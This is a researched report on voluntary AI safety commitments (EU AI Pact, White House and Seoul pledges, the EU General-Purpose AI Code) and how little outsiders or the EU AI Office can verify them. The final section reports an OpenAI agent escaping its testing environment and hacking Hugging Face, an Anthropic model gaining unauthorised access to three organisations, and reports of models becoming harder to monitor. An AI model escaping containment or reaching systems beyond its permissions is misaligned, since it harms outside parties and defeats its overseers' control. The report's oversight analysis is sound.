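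Bustamante describes X, Meta and Apple as sceptical about the EU's AI laws, but quotes none of them. Apple may well have been sceptical, but its absence could also mean that it saw no benefit in a public pledge. The Express Tribune's *Tech giants Apple and Meta refuse to sign EU’s new AI safety* (2024) noted that Anthropic and TikTok had also not signed.

Hostility to EU rules is unlikely to explain why Anthropic and Mistral did not sign the Pact. Both later signed the General-Purpose AI Code, and both have signed the code on AI-generated content. Mistral had already signed the General-Purpose AI Code when Meta refused it, according to The Brussels Times. Anthropic's and Mistral's absence from the Pact is weak evidence of how they prepare for the Act, since the General-Purpose AI Code covers the duties that matter most to a company whose main product is a model.

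Ceyhun Pehlivan, a technology lawyer at Linklaters, said in Bloomberg's report that companies outside the Pact might face peer pressure and "risk being singled out for not joining". The press did single them out, but Meta, Apple, Anthropic and Mistral were all still outside it in July 2026.

### Chinese developers signed only at Seoul

The Seoul commitments are the only one of the four instruments that Chinese model developers have signed. Zhipu.ai was one of the first 16 signatories, and the UK government highlighted the Chinese and Emirati companies when it announced the agreement. MiniMax and 01.ai signed in February 2025, days before the next summit, in Paris.

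None of these three is on the Pact's or the Code's list of signatories. DeepSeek has signed none of the four instruments, though MLex notes that its free model had unsettled Nvidia's share price only weeks before the February additions. Alibaba and Tencent, which develop their own models and have invested in both Zhipu.ai and MiniMax, have not signed any of the four either.

The Chinese companies Lenovo, Honor and Tuya, which mainly sell devices or the software that connects them, have signed the Pact. Lenovo has also signed both sections of the code on AI-generated content. A Chinese laboratory that offers a general-purpose model in the EU without signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is in the same legal position as Meta.

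## How anyone can tell whether the promises are kept

Nobody is assigned to check whether companies keep their promises under the Pact, the White House commitments or the Seoul commitments. Code signatories report to the AI Office, which can use the AI Act to demand more information, but most of what they submit does not have to be made public.

| Instrument | What companies report | To whom | Who checks |
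|---|---|---|---|
| The Pact | Progress on their pledges, by invitation | The Commission and the public | Nobody |
| White House commitments | Reports on significant new models; information about dangers | The public; other companies and governments | Nobody officially; researchers have tried |
| Seoul commitments | A safety framework, with more detail for trusted actors | The public; governments and others | Nobody officially |
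| The Code | Safety framework, model reports and incident reports for models with systemic risk; documentation on request | The AI Office | The AI Office |

### The Pact after its first year

The European Commission invited signatories to report publicly on their progress at an event on 15 December 2025, twelve months after their commitments were published. The Commission said the reports were mainly meant to offer insight and transparency. Companies were free to decline. The Commission's page on the Pact has a video of testimonies from signatories but does not list the companies that reported.

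The European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements* gives results only as totals, with no individual reports. According to the Commission, all signatories have started internal processes to meet the three core pledges, and more than half have gone further. The Commission does not explain how it arrived at these figures or name anyone who checked them. They almost certainly rest on the companies' own accounts, since nobody else had the job of inspecting more than 230 organisations.

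Starting a process is also much less than adopting a strategy or finishing a map. The bank in the earlier example could count towards the 100% as soon as an employee began listing its AI software, even if the list did not yet include the tool that ranks job applicants. Since every signatory passes, customers can't use the figure to tell which companies are diligent.

The claim that more than half went further is also hard to interpret. It could refer to the companies that added optional pledges, but the achievements page gives different examples: contributing to a collection of AI literacy practices, helping start-ups and smaller firms, and adapting existing tools and data-protection processes to the Act. Helping a start-up doesn't show that a company has kept a pledge on human oversight.

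The European Commission also reports that the Pact influenced legislation, stating that feedback on implementation informed its proposal for the AI Omnibus. It does not specify who gave the feedback or which changes it influenced. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, but that doesn't prove that signatories asked for the delay. The influence on the Omnibus may be the Pact's most consequential reported result, though it concerns the content of the rules more than the companies' conduct.

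### Scoring the White House commitments

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published a check on the White House commitments, something no government had arranged. They scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, giving a company a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. They did not use leaks or press reports, and they counted only information available by 31 December 2024.

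Two of the researchers independently scored every item. They agreed on 363 of the 480 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the ambiguous wording of the commitments. Since two people who had studied the text closely disagreed this often, a company and its critics are likely to disagree as well.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments varied widely:

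| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar marks | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The study gives two average scores for the security of model weights. The abstract reports 17%, with 11 companies at zero, while the detailed tables report 23%, with ten at zero. The whole difference is due to Palantir, which has all three points in the tables but is listed in the introduction among the companies with none. Either figure is the lowest average of the eight commitments.

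The 92% for watermarks overstates what companies did. Only eight of the 16 made models that produce sound or images, and many of the others received full marks because they had nothing to watermark. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reports requires companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reason not to disclose how they guard their weights, because the details could help a thief. A laboratory with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it.

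Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it is fair to judge the companies by what they disclose, because the companies made their promises publicly and have spoken in favour of transparency. They also point out that at least one company met each indicator on weight security, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping attackers. This is a good argument for disclosure, but the scores still don't measure security. The low score for weights mostly shows how little of that promise the public could confirm at the end of 2024.

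The method can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for steps towards a commitment even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with two organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A high score also does not prove that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies have a commercial reason to report that anyway.

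Several companies have published accounts of how they kept the commitments, but the researchers did not always accept them. Meta counted public documents about its models as information sharing, while the researchers required something beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not say that these covered its AI systems.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they have done for each commitment. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its voluntary commitments beside its actions, but they don't treat the page as proof that it met them. Each company's Pact declaration contains planned actions and a timeline, so outsiders could compare it with a public progress report to see what the company had finished and what was late.

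### Frameworks that outsiders can read but not test

Anyone can check whether a Seoul signatory has published a safety framework, but finding out whether the company follows it is much harder. If a company's own tests showed that a model had crossed a threshold and the company continued anyway, outsiders might never learn of it.

As Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported when the commitments came out, the Seoul text also lets companies withhold from the public details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. Companies should still share more with trusted actors, such as governments. The exception is reasonable for a test that reveals how to make a weapon, for example, but nobody outside the company has the job of deciding when it applies.

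An earlier promise had shown that sharing with governments can fail. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, four large developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet provided that access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who later helped write the Code, welcomed the new commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

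*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. These sources rarely show the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some developers give outsiders deeper access, but usually under individual contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. The developer can then influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published.

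The group proposes that independent auditors examine confidential material, including the inside of models, records of decisions and interviews with staff. It distinguishes four levels of assurance, the lowest of which corresponds to the best current practice, and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. If this is right, even an unusually open signatory can't currently prove to a determined sceptic that it has kept the Seoul stopping rule. Several members of the group work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they stand to gain from demand for audits, but their account of the obstacles doesn't depend on that interest.

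The White House accord of September 2026 promises external auditors. How much they add will depend on how much access they get and who controls their reports. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Even in California, where large developers must follow their published frameworks, the attorney general would first have to find out that a developer had failed to do so.

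### What the AI Office can see

Under the Code, signatories give the AI Office more information than the Seoul commitments require companies to publish. For example, model reports include samples of inputs and outputs, so the Office can compare a provider's summary of a test with some of what the model actually did. The Signatory Taskforce is a forum where signatories and the AI Office discuss how to apply the Code.

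A framework must also explain who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles that the provider must assign, which are oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The study offers a detailed checklist for this measure because it needs the most clarification. The study appeared in October 2026, more than a year after the Code, so what counts as compliance can still be disputed even under the Code, the most detailed of the four instruments.

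Before August 2026 the AI Office depended heavily on cooperation. In March, an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including the training data summary that the Act requires (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). All the largest Western developers except Meta had signed at least part of the Code by then, so signing it evidently did not guarantee openness.

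Since August the AI Office has also had a channel for complaints, a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These are for reporting suspected violations of the Act. No law requires a Pact signatory to map its high-risk systems, so an employee who knows the company never made the map it promised has no violation to report.

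The Office's capacity is limited. Before its enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to the title of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The gap between 40 and 160 is large, though the two numbers may not cover exactly the same jobs.

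In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Pour Demain and two other organisations argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The criticism also applies to the Code, because the provider runs or commissions most of the tests in its model report. Outside evaluators reduce this reliance on providers only if they are competent and independent. The AI Office has held a workshop on both requirements (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

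### The first formal requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Because it sent them under the AI Act, companies that had never signed the Code could receive them too. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

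Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These questions cover much of what Wang and colleagues had tried to establish from public documents, but the AI Office can require an answer.

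Not every provider received the security questions. Virkkunen said the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. She did not name the recipients, so the lack of a request is not evidence that a company's security is good or bad.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions. The Code had 22 signatories at the time, including xAI, so at least nine of these companies had signed no part of it. A company that ignores the first request can receive a second, and risks a fine if it doesn't answer.

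The Commission's public statements became firmer over the following weeks. On 1 September, Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). Ten days later, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

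### Two signatories under investigation

The statements followed two incidents over the summer, both involving companies that had signed the whole Code. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) relays in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had also reported that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies. These demands show the clearest practical difference between the Code and the Pact. If a Pact signatory submits a thin progress report,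 the Commission can't use the pledge to demand a better one.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. As of late November, the Commission was still gathering information and had announced no infringement finding or fine against either company. The requests show that the AI Office has doubts or questions, but they don't establish that either company broke the Act or departed from the Code.

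The investigation may fail if the Act doesn't cover a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question, and Constantin reports that some lawyers say the Act's research exemption excludes such testing. The Code does cover development, but the Commission can fine a provider only for infringing the Act. If the lawyers are right, the Code's promises about testing before release have no more legal force than a pledge under the Pact.
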